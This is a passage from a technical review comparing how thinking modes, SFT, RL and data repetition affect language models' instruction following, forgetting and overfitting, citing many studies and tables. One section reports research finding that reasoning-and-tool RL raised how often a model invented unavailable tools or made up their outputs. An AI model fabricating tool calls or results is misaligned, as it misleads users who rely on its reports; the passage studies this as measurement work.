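Thinking lowered the Qwen3 scores by only 0.55 to 3.52 points, and three of the Hunyuan models improved. But it changed the outcome on 10% to 20% of prompts for Qwen3, and on even more for Hunyuan. Qwen3-8B passed 406 prompts with thinking off. Thinking fixed 28 failures (5.2%) and caused 35 new ones (6.5%), leaving 399 passes, a drop of seven prompts or 1.30 points. If each of the 63 changes were equally likely to go either way, a gap at least this large would occur more than 40% of the time. Even the drop in Qwen3-1.7B could be chance, but all five Qwen3 models scored lower, which suggests there may be a small real loss.

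Any small edit to a prompt would probably cause some of these changes, so the types of instruction that improved or got worse are more informative than the number of changes. Senthil Kumar sorted IFEval's 25 types of instruction by how thinking affected them in Qwen3. Five types mostly improved, all of which require counting or coordination across the whole answer, such as reaching a word count. Nine types consistently got worse, and these mostly depend on exact form, such as all-lowercase text, no commas or a fixed closing phrase. Thinking raised the pass rate by 5.3 points in the first group and lowered it by 8.5 points in the second.

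The groups came from the Qwen3 results, so Qwen3 was bound to show this split. The Hunyuan models are a fairer test, and all four also showed it, gaining 10.6 to 20.1 points on the counting group and losing 5.3 to 9.6 on the exact-form group. So a model can do better on average when it thinks but follow some instructions, such as leaving out commas, less reliably.

Longer answers explain part of the exact-form penalty, since they have more places for a stray comma. When Senthil Kumar compared only pairs of answers with similar word counts, the penalty shrank from 8.5 points to about 2. But this comparison may overcorrect. One of the nine instruction types asks the model to repeat the prompt, and an answer that omits the repetition is usually shorter, so matching on length excludes some of the failures.

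An experiment by Senthil Kumar suggests that turning thinking on changes how the model processes the prompt, as well as what it writes afterward. For 156 cases in which thinking had made an exact-form instruction fail, Senthil Kumar recorded the model's internal activations as it read the prompt with thinking off, then copied them into the thinking-on run, one layer and component at a time, generating a new response each time. In 52% of the cases, at least one new response followed the instruction. Some of these cases would have succeeded by chance, since each had dozens of attempts.

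Comparisons with thinking turned on and off also give mixed results on other tasks. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) asked models whether strings were palindromes. Thinking lowered Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy from 95.2% to 88.6% when the prompt included four solved examples, but raised it from 91.9% to 95.5% when there were none. It made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B. Larni and colleagues point out that the switch also changes the chat template and output length, so the comparison tests a setting available to users rather than the effect of the reasoning trace alone.

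*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) compares 11 models with thinking on and off, measuring a trait it calls "warm restraint." Turning thinking on made none of them significantly worse. Large drops appeared only between chat and reasoning models that developers had trained separately, so anyone who compared only those pairs would have wrongly blamed thinking.

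### Prompting ordinary models to reason

A year before the Qwen3 comparison, *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reported much larger losses. It compared direct answers with answers from the same weights when prompted to think step by step about the instruction. The tests were IFEval and ComplexBench, a harder test whose instructions can depend on one another. Of 14 models, 13 got worse on IFEval and all got worse on ComplexBench. Llama 3 8B Instruct fell from 75.2% to 59.0% on IFEval, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell only from 90.6% to 90.2%.

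Most of these were ordinary instruct models, so reasoning post-training cannot have caused their losses. Those losses are the clearest evidence that writing out reasoning can lower a score by itself.

Li and colleagues looked for the cause in the models' attention weights. As a language model produces each token, it draws on the earlier tokens in proportion to these weights, which add up to 1. The researchers had GPT-4o mark the parts of each prompt that stated a constraint. They then measured the average weight on each marked token while the model wrote its answer, and compared the two runs:

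Δβ = β_direct − β_reasoning

β is that average weight, so a positive Δβ means that the constraints received less attention after a trace. Δβ was positive in most cases. In the two small models with plotted results, the drop in attention was larger on average where reasoning had made the answer worse.

Some drop in attention to the constraints is unavoidable, because the trace adds tokens and all tokens share a fixed total of attention. A model that spread its attention evenly would give each token of a 200-token prompt 0.5% before reasoning and 0.125% after a 600-token trace, even though it favored nothing over the constraints. The difference between harmed and unharmed answers is more informative, but it is only a correlation. Li and colleagues also found almost no relation between trace length and the effect of reasoning (correlations from −0.18 to 0.15 across models), whereas longer traces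 should do more damage if dilution were the main problem.

They also tried four remedies. Adding corrected examples to the prompt often lowered IFEval scores sharply, with Llama 3.1 70B falling from 77.3% to 44.5%. Having the model review and revise its answer worked well for many larger models. It raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 57.7% to 74.3%, compared with 63.6% without reasoning, although a fair comparison would also let the model revise its direct answer. Review hurt the smallest instruct models and most models on ComplexBench. Letting the model decide whether to reason helped throughout ComplexBench but helped less on IFEval.

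The fourth remedy, a separate classifier trained for each model to decide when the model should reason, gave the most consistent gains. It raised Llama 3 8B Instruct's IFEval score from 59.0% to 69.7%. However, 10 of the 13 models in the results table still scored lower with the classifier than when they answered directly, so much of the benefit probably came from turning reasoning off.

In later work, built-in thinking lowered Qwen3's scores by far less than the 16 points that Llama 3 8B lost, perhaps because the Qwen3 models had been trained to move from a trace to an answer. Reasoning models can also learn to follow instructions better. *Beyond the Trade-off* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) gave R1-Distill-Qwen-7B further RL that rewarded it for meeting constraints, with mathematics and science problems mixed in. The model's IFEval score rose from 61.7% to 71.7%, and its average on six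 reasoning and knowledge benchmarks stayed at 52.0%. Its score on one of the six, the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, fell from 38.7% to 36.0%, but gains on other benchmarks offset this.

Absolute scores from different papers are not comparable. Li and colleagues report that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scores 30.9% on IFEval, half of what Ren and colleagues report for the same model before they trained it further. The scoring method does not explain the gap, because Li and colleagues counted individual instructions, which is more lenient.

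### Training on mathematics without controlling the trace

Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, changed the models' weights instead. They built MathIF, a set of 420 mathematics problems, each with one to three extra instructions, such as answering in Chinese or using exactly three bullet points. They then trained four Qwen models on about 40,000 mathematics problems. For SFT they used 18,000 correct traces from QwQ-32B, none longer than 8,192 tokens. For RL they rewarded correct final answers and, in one variant, also gave a small reward for using the markers that show the start and end of a reasoning trace.

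In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage of MathIF prompts on which the model followed every instruction, and the second is its average score on mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | Before training | SFT | SFT, then RL | RL alone | RL with format reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.00 / 1.21 | 7.86 / 4.20 | 7.86 / 12.54 | 9.52 / 14.58 | 10.95 / 11.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.95 / 13.59 | 7.86 / 23.10 | 7.62 / 32.82 | 10.48 / 28.39 | 14.52 / 24.80 |
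| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.28 / 18.91 | 7.86 / 14.39 | 7.14 / 24.71 | 8.33 / 24.88 | 7.62 / 23.95 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.76 / 20.68 | 8.09 / 29.11 | 8.57 / 40.65 | 7.85 / 32.61 | 7.86 / 32.66 |

Mathematics scores rose in 15 of the 16 runs, and instruction-following scores fell in 15 of the 16. Most of the falls were tiny. Qwen2.5-7B followed instructions on 67 prompts before SFT and 33 after, but none of the other three models lost more than nine prompts. Those three started at about 10%, so their scores had little room to fall. None of the four models is labelled "Instruct", so they were apparently base models with little or no training in following instructions. For the three with low starting scores, the runs mainly show that mathematics training does not teach a model to follow instructions.

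Fu and colleagues did not hold trace length fixed in these runs. Training on long traces changes the model's weights and also makes it write long traces during the test, so either could have caused Qwen2.5-7B's decline.

They tested length separately. When they extended the traces of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B by adding the word "Wait" each time the model was about to finish, it obeyed a steadily smaller share of instructions. They also gave this model more RL with different caps on response length. With a cap of about 1,000 tokens, obedience rose from 17.14% to 19.05% and the mathematics average fell from 36.13% to 28.73%. With a cap of about 8,000, obedience fell to 14.29% and the mathematics average rose to 39.82%. The changes in obedience amount to only 8 and 12 prompts, respectively.

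Their most useful test for separating the two causes repeated the user's instructions at the end of the reasoning trace, just before the answer, without changing the model's weights. Instruction following in Qwen3-32B rose from 43.81% to 59.29%, while the share of correct solutions fell from 70.00% to 63.81%. The model could therefore follow many of the instructions it had been breaking. Because the trace was still long, length alone doesn't explain the failures. The distance between the instructions and the answer may matter more.

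### Ruling out a rival explanation

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) give a good example of how to test rival explanations for a side effect of training. They studied models that call outside tools, such as a clock or a weather service. They wrote requests that needed one of 296 tools, withheld the tool, and counted how often the model invented it or made up its output. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did so 34.8% of the time before RL that taught it to reason and then use tools, and 90.2% of the time after.

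A general decline in following instructions can hardly explain the 55-point rise in invented calls. Such a decline should also have sharply lowered scores on instruction-following tests, but IFEval fell only from 62.4 to 59.8 and ComplexBench from 60.8 to 59.4. The score on a separate test of tool calling rose from 13.6 to 23.5. However, IFEval mostly tests the form of an answer, so the model may have lost a narrower skill, such as admitting that it cannot do something.

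Yin and colleagues tested two more explanations in a similar way. To see whether the model had overfitted to tool-use data, they trained it only on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and invented calls still increased. To see whether RL itself was responsible, they repeated the tool training without the thinking step, and invented calls rose only to 41.4%.

The second comparison is confounded because the model that trained with thinking also learned its task better, reaching a reward of 0.45 against 0.28. Part of the gap may therefore reflect how far training had progressed. Comparing checkpoints with equal rewards would help to settle this.

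The experiment also does not show whether the trained model would invent fewer tools if it answered without thinking. In Qwen3-8B, switching thinking on raised the rate from 4.1% to 5.4%, a difference of about four requests. When the prompt offered an irrelevant tool, the rise was much larger, from 36.2% to 56.8%. Thinking can thus increase invented calls without changing the weights, but these figures come from a different model and cannot show how much thinking contributed to the 90.2%.

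### The four-cell comparison

Separating the two effects takes four measurements, with the old and new weights each tested with and without thinking. The usual comparison of an instruct model with its reasoning descendant uses only two of them, and its result combines both effects:

new on − old off = (new off − old off) + (new on − new off)

The first bracket is the effect of training when neither model thinks. The second is the effect of thinking in the new model.

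The old weights' score with thinking off shows whether the skill existed before training. These weights must come from the actual starting checkpoint, not a related model.

If the old weights score lower with thinking on than with it off, this shows that reasoning can do damage without reasoning training. An instruct model usually has no thinking mode, so researchers have to prompt it to reason, and its traces will probably be shorter than the new model's. They could also insert the new model's trace and have the old weights write only the answer.

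If the post-trained model scores well with thinking turned off, the skill survived training. A low score is harder to interpret, because a model trained to always think may do badly without a reasoning trace even if it has lost no skill.

Researchers must also check that a model actually stops reasoning when its reasoning mode is off. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 models never to show any working, but the models still answered at length a third of the time. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen4-Max scored only 2.7 points higher on competition problems when prompted to reason than when asked for a direct answer. The gap was 16.0 points when the researchers wrote the start of the direct answer themselves and stopped the model after 16 tokens, which left no room for working. This method suits answers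 that are a number or a letter, but not longer tasks such as writing an essay without commas. The method also matters for current flagship models from three leading developers, which no longer let users switch reasoning off.

The score with **new weights and thinking on** is the one users of the reasoning model normally get. It combines the effects of training and thinking, so it gives little evidence about the cause of a capability loss until the other cells are filled.

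Suppose again that an instruct model scores 80% on questions that require a letter as the answer. The invented results below show how the other cells change the diagnosis.

| Old, off | Old, on | New, off | New, on | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 80% | 70% | Thinking causes the drop, with either set of weights |
| 80% | 80% | 70% | 70% | Training causes the drop; forgetting, overfitting and the data mixture all remain possible |
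| 80% | 80% | 80% | 70% | The skill survives, but training has made thinking harmful to it |
| 80% | 80% | 70% | 80% | The new model needs its trace to do what the old one did without it |

The remedy for the losses in the first and third rows is to change how the model thinks, or to turn thinking off for such questions. Only the second row shows a loss in both modes. Researchers should track individual questions across all four cells, as in the survey of released models.

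*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports three scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 MATH problems. The model scored 74.96% without thinking before training. After one training recipe, it scored 83.38% with thinking and 47.26% without. The usual comparison, between the original model without thinking and the trained model with it, would show a gain of about 8 points but miss the fall of about 28 points without thinking. The no-thinking answers averaged 609 tokens before training and 871 after, so they probably also contained some reasoning, which can leak into the no-thinking mode of hybrid models.

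Kou and colleagues' study of "some" comes closest to the full comparison because it also tested successive checkpoints of OLMo-3, an open model. Without thinking, the share of answers using the everyday reading fell from 75.6% in the base model to 39.7% after SFT on reasoning traces, so training alone changed the answers. At the later preference-tuning checkpoint, thinking lowered the share by a further 32.1 points. After the final stage of RL, the share without thinking had fallen to 32.1% and thinking lowered it by only 2.6 points, so most of the shift away from the everyday reading was by then present before the model wrote a trace.

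## Tracking overfitting and old skills through a training run

The OLMo-3 checkpoints showed at which stage of training the answers changed, but not whether the model was overfitting at the time. To find that out, researchers record three things at every checkpoint: the loss on the training examples, the loss on unseen examples of the same kind, and a score on either an old skill or a shifted version of the new task. Training loss nearly always falls, so it mainly confirms that training is working. Researchers use the loss on unseen examples to detect overfitting and the third score to detect forgetting.

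If a skill declines while loss on unseen data is still falling, as with the invented laboratory A, overfitting did not cause the decline. A decline that begins only after that loss starts rising is harder to interpret. Overfitting may have caused it, but by then the model has also taken more training steps, which can cause forgetting without overfitting.

### Forgetting before overfitting sets in

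Bethune and colleagues tracked these curves over 1,500 fine-tuning runs. They pretrained five GPT-2-style models and fine-tuned each on 300,000 to 30 million tokens from a single domain. Pretraining text made up 0% to 5% of the fine-tuning mixture. Every run lasted 12,000 steps, long enough for loss on unseen text to fall and then rise. They report forgetting at the point where this loss was lowest, which is where a developer would normally stop training.

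In their law, the rise in pretraining loss by that point is A·D^β / ((1 + B·p)·N)^α + E, with D for unique fine-tuning tokens, N for parameters and p for the share of pretraining text. For scientific papers A is 1,523, and the other constants are those given earlier. For the smallest model, with 30 million tokens and no replay, the first term is

1,523 × 30,000,000^0.30 / 41,000,000^0.74 ≈ 1,523 × 175 / 430,000 ≈ 0.62

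Adding 1% replay has the same effect in the law as making the model more than six times as large, and it lowers the term to 0.16. The table gives the same calculation for two other domains and for the largest model.

| Fine-tuning text | 41M parameters, no replay | 41M, 1% replay | 1.27B, no replay | 1.27B, 1% replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Mathematics exercises | 1.76 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.005 |
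| English Wikipedia | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The mathematics exercises are much less similar to the pretraining text than Wikipedia is, and in the small model they cause about 14 times as much forgetting. With 1% replay, the two cause almost the same amount.

The constant E adds another 0.05 or 0.06 to every figure. Bethune and colleagues attribute this to the learning rate, which was higher in fine-tuning than at the end of pretraining and would have raised the loss even if the model had trained only on pretraining text. For the largest model fine-tuned on scientific papers, the total rise in loss is therefore about 0.11 without replay and 0.07 with it, so replay removes only about a third of the rise. The law's predictions are off by 0.5% on average, which is 0.015 on a loss of 3. This error is small enough for the small model's figures to be useful, but too large to distinguish between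 the smallest figures in the table.

According to the law, increasing the unique data for the 41-million-parameter model on scientific papers from 300,000 to 30 million tokens raises the forgetting term from 0.16 to 0.62. By a companion law in the same study, it also lowers the best loss on unseen papers from 2.67 to 2.16. The model takes more steps to reach its best loss when it has more data, so this comparison changes both the amount of data and the number of steps. Comparing the runs at the same step would show whether the extra data itself increases forgetting.

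Replay needs surprisingly little text. One run with 1% replay had used only about 600,000 pretraining tokens by the low point. The text has to be varied, though. In a long run with a very small stock of pretraining text, the same passages recurred so often that the model overfitted them, and pretraining loss rose.

### How far the forgetting law extends

The law predicts that larger models forget less, and the survey of released models showed the same tendency. But *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that forgetting seemed to get worse with size in models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Those runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which forgetting also increased with size between 1 and 7 billion parameters.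 The law's size term is therefore a poor guide to models much larger than those Bethune and colleagues trained.

Size may matter mainly because larger models have more spare capacity for new material. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model of 6 million parameters on 17,000 tokens per parameter, which nearly exhausted its capacity. It could then improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English, even with a penalty for changing its predictions on earlier text. A model of the same size with far less pretraining learned Spanish without getting worse at English. Bethune and colleagues used 100 tokens per parameter throughout, but developers of small models sometimes use tens of thousands, so a small released model could forget more than the law predicts.

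Replay is also harder when the original pretraining text is secret, as it is for most released models. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and replayed text from OLMo 3's pretraining data in place of Llama's. Ordinary training on this substitute text caused more forgetting than no replay, perhaps because the model had two new kinds of text to learn. Penalizing the KL divergence from the original model almost eliminated the forgetting, both on the substitute text and on text that Llama had generated. They measured forgetting by accuracy on science and general-knowledge questions, which suggests that the benefit of replay extends beyond pretraining loss.

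None of these models was trained to write reasoning traces. The next experiments tested a skill closer to reasoning, but in a much narrower setting.

### A card game with a changed rule

In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues trained models on GeneralPoints, a game in which the player combines four cards into a formula that equals 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the out-of-distribution test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt stated these new values. For the cards 1, 3, king and 6, (10 × 3) − (6 ÷ 1) is a correct answer under the training rule, and (6 × (13 − 1)) ÷ 3 is correct under the new rule.

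LLaMA-3.2-11B-Vision learned the answer format first. At checkpoint 10, 80% of its steps on the new-rule problems had an illegal format, and by checkpoint 50 almost none did. Its accuracy under the new rule peaked at checkpoint 140 and then declined, while its loss on unseen problems under the training rule kept falling. Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy under the new rule peaked at checkpoint 120. In one run, new-rule accuracy fell from 16.2% at checkpoint 100 to 4.7% at checkpoint 1,200, while accuracy under the training rule rose from 24.8% to 76.1%.

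Even at its peak, LLaMA solved only 41 of the 234 new-rule problems (17.5%). It solved 40 at checkpoint 100, so the exact position of the peak means little. The later fall from 38 correct answers to 11 is far too large to be chance.

Jin and colleagues conclude that the model forgot without overfitting. They are right that it did not overfit, since its results on unseen problems of the kind it was trained on kept improving. It is less clear that the decline should be called forgetting. The model solved none of the new-rule problems at checkpoint 10, so the skill it lost was mostly one it had learned earlier in the same run, and it lost that skill while still training on the same data.

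The test also changes a rule that never varied in training. Learning that "a king is worth 10" helps a model on every training problem with a king, but makes it fail when the prompt gives the king another value, even if its arithmetic is as good as ever. On this interpretation, the decline is specialization to the training distribution.

Jin and colleagues' description of the outputs supports this reading. They write that after checkpoint 50 the model increasingly failed to convert face cards to their new values, but was more likely to find a correct formula when it did convert them. Their error counts don't support this description, however. Wrong-number errors fell from 20.6% of steps at checkpoint 30 to 2.9% at checkpoint 150. The counts end there, before most of the decline in accuracy.

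### Grading by the old rule

A simple way to tell overfitting from lost arithmetic skill is to grade the same answers by the training rule too. A model that still treats kings as 10 will fail under the new rule but pass under the training rule, while a model that can no longer do the arithmetic will fail under both.

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) ran this check on the same game with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B. They also trained versions on several card rules, with the rule stated in each prompt, and versions that learned from worked reasoning as well. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. For the last column, the prompt stated a new rule, but the grader applied the training rule.

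| Model and training data | Training rule | Face cards worth 5 | Face cards worth 11, 12, 13 | New rule in prompt, old rule in grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, one rule | 71 | 0 | 0 | 68 |
| Llama, several rules | 82 | 64 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama, several rules with reasoning | 97 | 93 | 89 | 0 |
| Qwen, one rule | 61 | 23 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen, several rules | 78 | 71 | 7 | 0 |
| Qwen, several rules with reasoning | 96 | 93 | 89 | 0 |

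Llama trained on one rule kept its arithmetic skills and, despite the prompt, continued to play by the old rule almost as well as before. Qwen solved only 1% under the old rule, so continued use of that rule does not explain its low scores. In a second game, where the player pushes boxes around a grid, both models kept using the old names for the moves after the prompt had renamed them.

Lin and colleagues also tracked how often the models applied the stated rule. The models usually applied it at the start of training, but soon did so much less often. They lost a skill they had, which can fairly be called "forgetting", and the training data caused it. When every prompt states the same rule, training doesn't penalize a model for ignoring it, and adding more examples with that rule wouldn't change this. Varying the rule would, because a model that ignored it would then get answers wrong.

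Training on varied rules did not help the models when face cards were worth 11, 12 and 13, as in Jin and colleagues' test. Accuracy stayed at 6% or 7% until the models also learned from worked reasoning. No number above 10 appeared in the training problems, so the test combines a changed rule with unfamiliar numbers, and either could cause a decline in accuracy.

To distinguish specialization from a loss of arithmetic skill, researchers could grade each of Jin and colleagues' checkpoints on new-rule prompts by the old rule as well as the new one. They could also add one test that changes only the rule (face cards worth 5) and another that changes only the numbers (number cards above 10). If the model is specializing, its answers to new-rule prompts should score higher under the old rule as they score lower under the new one. If accuracy with large number cards also fell from an earlier peak,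 the model would be losing some of its arithmetic skill too.

### What reinforcement learning restored

Jin and colleagues then applied RL to LLaMA from many SFT checkpoints. RL restored new-rule accuracy only when it started between checkpoints 420 and 1,200, and accuracy rarely exceeded the early SFT peak. They attribute these limits to the reward, since RL learns from the contrast between better and worse answers and so learns little when nearly all answers fail or nearly all succeed. In the range where RL helped, LLaMA solved roughly 40% to 80% of problems under the training rule.

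Qwen showed a similar window with a different RL algorithm. All eight runs that started between checkpoints 400 and 1,100 raised new-rule accuracy, by 1.3 to 5.6 points, and all five that started later lowered it. With 234 test problems, most of these changes could individually be chance, but the consistent pattern is harder to attribute to chance. The best score after RL, 19.7%, only equaled the best score before it. The 40%-to-80% guideline did not hold for Qwen, since RL helped when the model solved only 32% of training-rule problems and hurt when it solved 61%.

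In an experiment closer to ordinary reasoning training, Jin and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematical reasoning traces from the Open-R1 project and then applied RL on mathematics problems.

| Measure (%) | Starting model | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average pass@k | 59.7 | 62.5 | 62.9 |
| Six other benchmarks, average | 55.3 | 51.1 | 54.6 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 61.4 | 52.1 | 52.3 |
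| Broad knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 67.1 | 65.7 | 71.4 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 67.0 | 59.5 | 65.2 |

Here the starting model had the highest average on the other benchmarks, so there is no sign of the early rise seen in the card game. Mathematics scores improved as that average fell, so overfitting probably did not cause the decline.

RL appears to have recovered 3.5 of the 4.2 points lost on average, but instruction following regained only 0.2 of its 9.2 lost points. The average recovered partly because scores on MMLU-Pro and another knowledge test rose above their starting levels. Rewarding correct mathematics does little to reinforce following formatting requests, which may be why instruction following stayed low.

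RL can also cause losses. When Jin and colleagues trained the same starting model with 400 steps of RL and no SFT, its score on graduate-level science questions fell from 33.9% to 15.2%, and its safety score from 74.5% to 6.5%. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), which studied RL for models that act as agents, reports that success outside the training domains declined throughout RL. The decline was smaller in domains that earlier SFT had covered.

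### Changes in the direction of the weights

To see what had changed inside the card-playing models, Jin and colleagues split their weight matrices into directions and strengths with a standard method, singular value decomposition:

W = U Σ Vᵀ

The columns of V and U are called singular vectors. Each column of V is a direction in the matrix's input, and the corresponding column of U is the matching direction in its output. The numbers in Σ, called singular values, set how strongly the matrix passes a signal from each input direction to the matching output direction.

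The researchers took the weights from the end of SFT and restored either the strengths or the directions from the checkpoint with the best new-rule accuracy. Restoring the directions changed the scores much more than restoring the strengths, which had almost no effect. In LLaMA, new-rule accuracy recovered when they restored the 768 strongest directions and the 1,024 weakest, but restoring the strongest 2,560 badly reduced accuracy under the training rule. Qwen's new-rule accuracy changed little.

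The strengths had changed by no more than 0.005, so nearly all of the difference between the two checkpoints had to lie in the directions. Restoring every direction therefore comes close to loading the old weights, which makes the result less surprising. The useful finding is that restoring a subset was enough for LLaMA, which suggests that a developer could protect some directions and train the rest.

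Jin and colleagues tried to preserve new-rule accuracy by removing from each SFT update the part that lay along the strongest directions. At checkpoint 1,200, new-rule accuracy was 7.7% with this protection and 4.7% without it, a difference of seven problems, while accuracy under the training rule was almost the same. At checkpoint 1,100, the unprotected model did slightly better. The method, which they call preliminary, prevented only a small part of the model's decline from its peak.

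### Skills that dip and then recover

Training on reasoning traces can also weaken other skills at first and then improve them. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained base models on 20,480 mathematical traces for eight epochs and tested the checkpoints on other skills. Qwen3-14B-Base at first got worse at programming, science questions and following instructions, then recovered and finished above its starting scores. Its IFEval score was 64.2% before training, lower after one epoch and 68.9% at the end, so testing only after the first epoch would have shown a loss that further training reversed.

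Not every model recovered. InternLM2.5-20B ended at 46.9% on IFEval, down from 51.1%, and a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters gained little or got worse on every benchmark. These were base models, which have fewer skills to lose than instruct models, and where their scores rose above the starting level they were learning new skills as well as keeping old ones.

*Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, suggests that the opposite curves may reflect different test tasks. The card game supports this, because its fixed rule teaches models to ignore part of the prompt. But different tasks can't be the whole explanation, because when Jin and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B on the Open-R1 traces, its IFEval score fell at every checkpoint they reported, from 54.2% at the start to 39.4% at checkpoint 2,400. The lack of recovery may be partly due to the model's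 smaller size, since recovery in Ren and colleagues' runs was weaker in smaller models.

The dip may also come partly from thinking. In Ren and colleagues' runs, traces grew sharply early in training and then shortened, and scores tended to be lowest when traces were longest. Testing each checkpoint with thinking turned off, or with a fixed limit on trace length, would show how much of the dip remains.

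But shorter traces are not a reliable sign of recovery. *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (Singh, Singha et al., 2025) tracked RL runs on code, mathematics and commonsense questions, and tested each model on the two subjects it had not trained on. Those scores began to fall rapidly just as the traces started to shorten. The paper shows this only in a plot that combines results, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, the drop is reason enough to test old skills directly at each checkpoint.

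## Repeating a small dataset compared with adding new examples

Overfitting and forgetting tend to increase together during a training run. Researchers can separate them by fixing the number of updates and varying how often each example appears. With one example per update, 51,200 updates can be one pass (an epoch) over 51,200 examples or 32 passes over 1,600. The 32-pass model should lose more capability if overfitting is the cause, while the two models should lose about the same if the cause is the amount of training.

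This comparison is the most direct test of overfitting because it changes the number of unique examples, as the standard remedy for overfitting does, without adding any training. It doesn't perfectly isolate overfitting, because the 32-pass model is also trained on less varied data.

### Many passes over a few reasoning traces

Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared repeating examples with adding new ones on three base models. They took reasoning traces on mathematics, code, instruction following and general conversation from Olmo 3's post-training data, and made nested sets of 200 to 51,200 traces. They trained on each set for 1 to 256 epochs, with a limit of 51,200 updates, and started every run from the original base model.

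The table shows the runs with 51,200 updates. Scores are average percentages on two years of the AIME competition and on GPQA, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. The third column gives the share of tokens in the training traces that Olmo3-7B predicted correctly, which measures memorization.

| Epochs | Traces | Training tokens predicted (Olmo) | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
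|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 75.7 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 25,600 | 78.8 | 22.6 | 18.9 | 16.2 |
| 4 | 12,800 | 84.1 | 27.6 | 25.4 | 21.8 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 92.2 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 98.0 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 100.0 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
| 64 | 800 | 100.0 | 38.9 | 34.4 | 18.7 |
| 128 | 400 | 100.0 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

Olmo3-7B's average reasoning score was 39% after 32 epochs on 1,600 traces, compared with 17% after one epoch on 51,200. By the usual measure, the model trained on repeated traces was overfitting badly, because its training loss approached zero while its loss on 1,000 held-out traces kept rising. Its reasoning score still improved until about the point where it had memorized the training traces.

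Kopiczko and colleagues measured forgetting after repeated training on 200 traces and after single passes over increasingly large sets, with equal numbers of updates. Both lowered Olmo3-7B's MMLU score, but repetition lowered it less. The model trained on repeated data fitted its data more closely yet forgot less, which is hard to explain if overfitting causes the forgetting. Bethune and colleagues' law also links more unique data to more forgetting, but their larger datasets came with more training steps. Kopiczko and colleagues kept the number of steps equal, so the extra data itself seems to matter.

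The content of the traces mattered surprisingly little. In another experiment, Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B for 16 epochs on traces that ended in a wrong answer. It scored 29.3% on GPQA, compared with 23.4% after training on traces with correct answers, and the AIME scores were similar. One possible explanation is that the wrong traces came from harder problems, but the result also fits the researchers' suggestion that repetition brings out a skill the base model already has rather than teaching a new one.

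### Learning to finish an answer

Much of the gain came from the model finishing more of its answers. After one epoch, only 24% of Olmo3-7B's outputs finished within the 30,000-token limit, compared with 89% after 32 epochs. An unfinished output usually gives no final answer, so it counts as wrong. An appendix to the study separates this effect from the rest of the gain on GPQA.

| Training | Outputs that finished | Correct, all outputs | Correct, finished outputs only |
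|---|---|---|---|
| 1 epoch, 51,200 traces | 30.8% | 13.3% | 43.0% |
| 4 epochs, 12,800 traces | 61.6% | 28.2% | 45.7% |
| 16 epochs, 3,200 traces | 98.6% | 40.0% | 40.6% |

Overall accuracy tripled, but accuracy among finished outputs hardly changed, so on this test repetition mostly taught the model to stop and answer. It may also have improved the reasoning somewhat, because the single-epoch model probably finished the easier questions, while the 16-epoch model answered nearly every question. The study's main results give lower GPQA scores for the same three settings (11.5%, 20.2% and 34.0%), so the exact figures are uncertain.

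It is unclear why the model didn't learn to finish when trained for one epoch. It saw the end of a trace 51,200 times in both kinds of run, so it did not lack examples of stopping.

Kopiczko and colleagues chose each model's learning rate by testing the single-epoch setting, then used that rate for all of that model's runs. This should have favored fresh data, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the single-epoch runs' low scores. But the learning rate could explain some of the Qwen models' decline at high epoch counts, where a lower rate might have worked better. Qwen3-4B, which declined most, also had the highest rate.

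The forgetting result is narrower than the reasoning result. The researchers scored MMLU by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the answer choices, without generating text, so the test cannot detect overlong answers or ignored formatting instructions. The experiment also used base models, which have little instruction-following ability to lose, so it can't show how the same repetition would affect an instruct model.

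### The same comparison in other settings

Ren and colleagues, whose models showed the dip and recovery described earlier, made a similar comparison with a larger model and more varied tests. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base for 640 updates of 32 examples each, either for one epoch on about 20,000 mathematical traces or for eight epochs on about 2,500.

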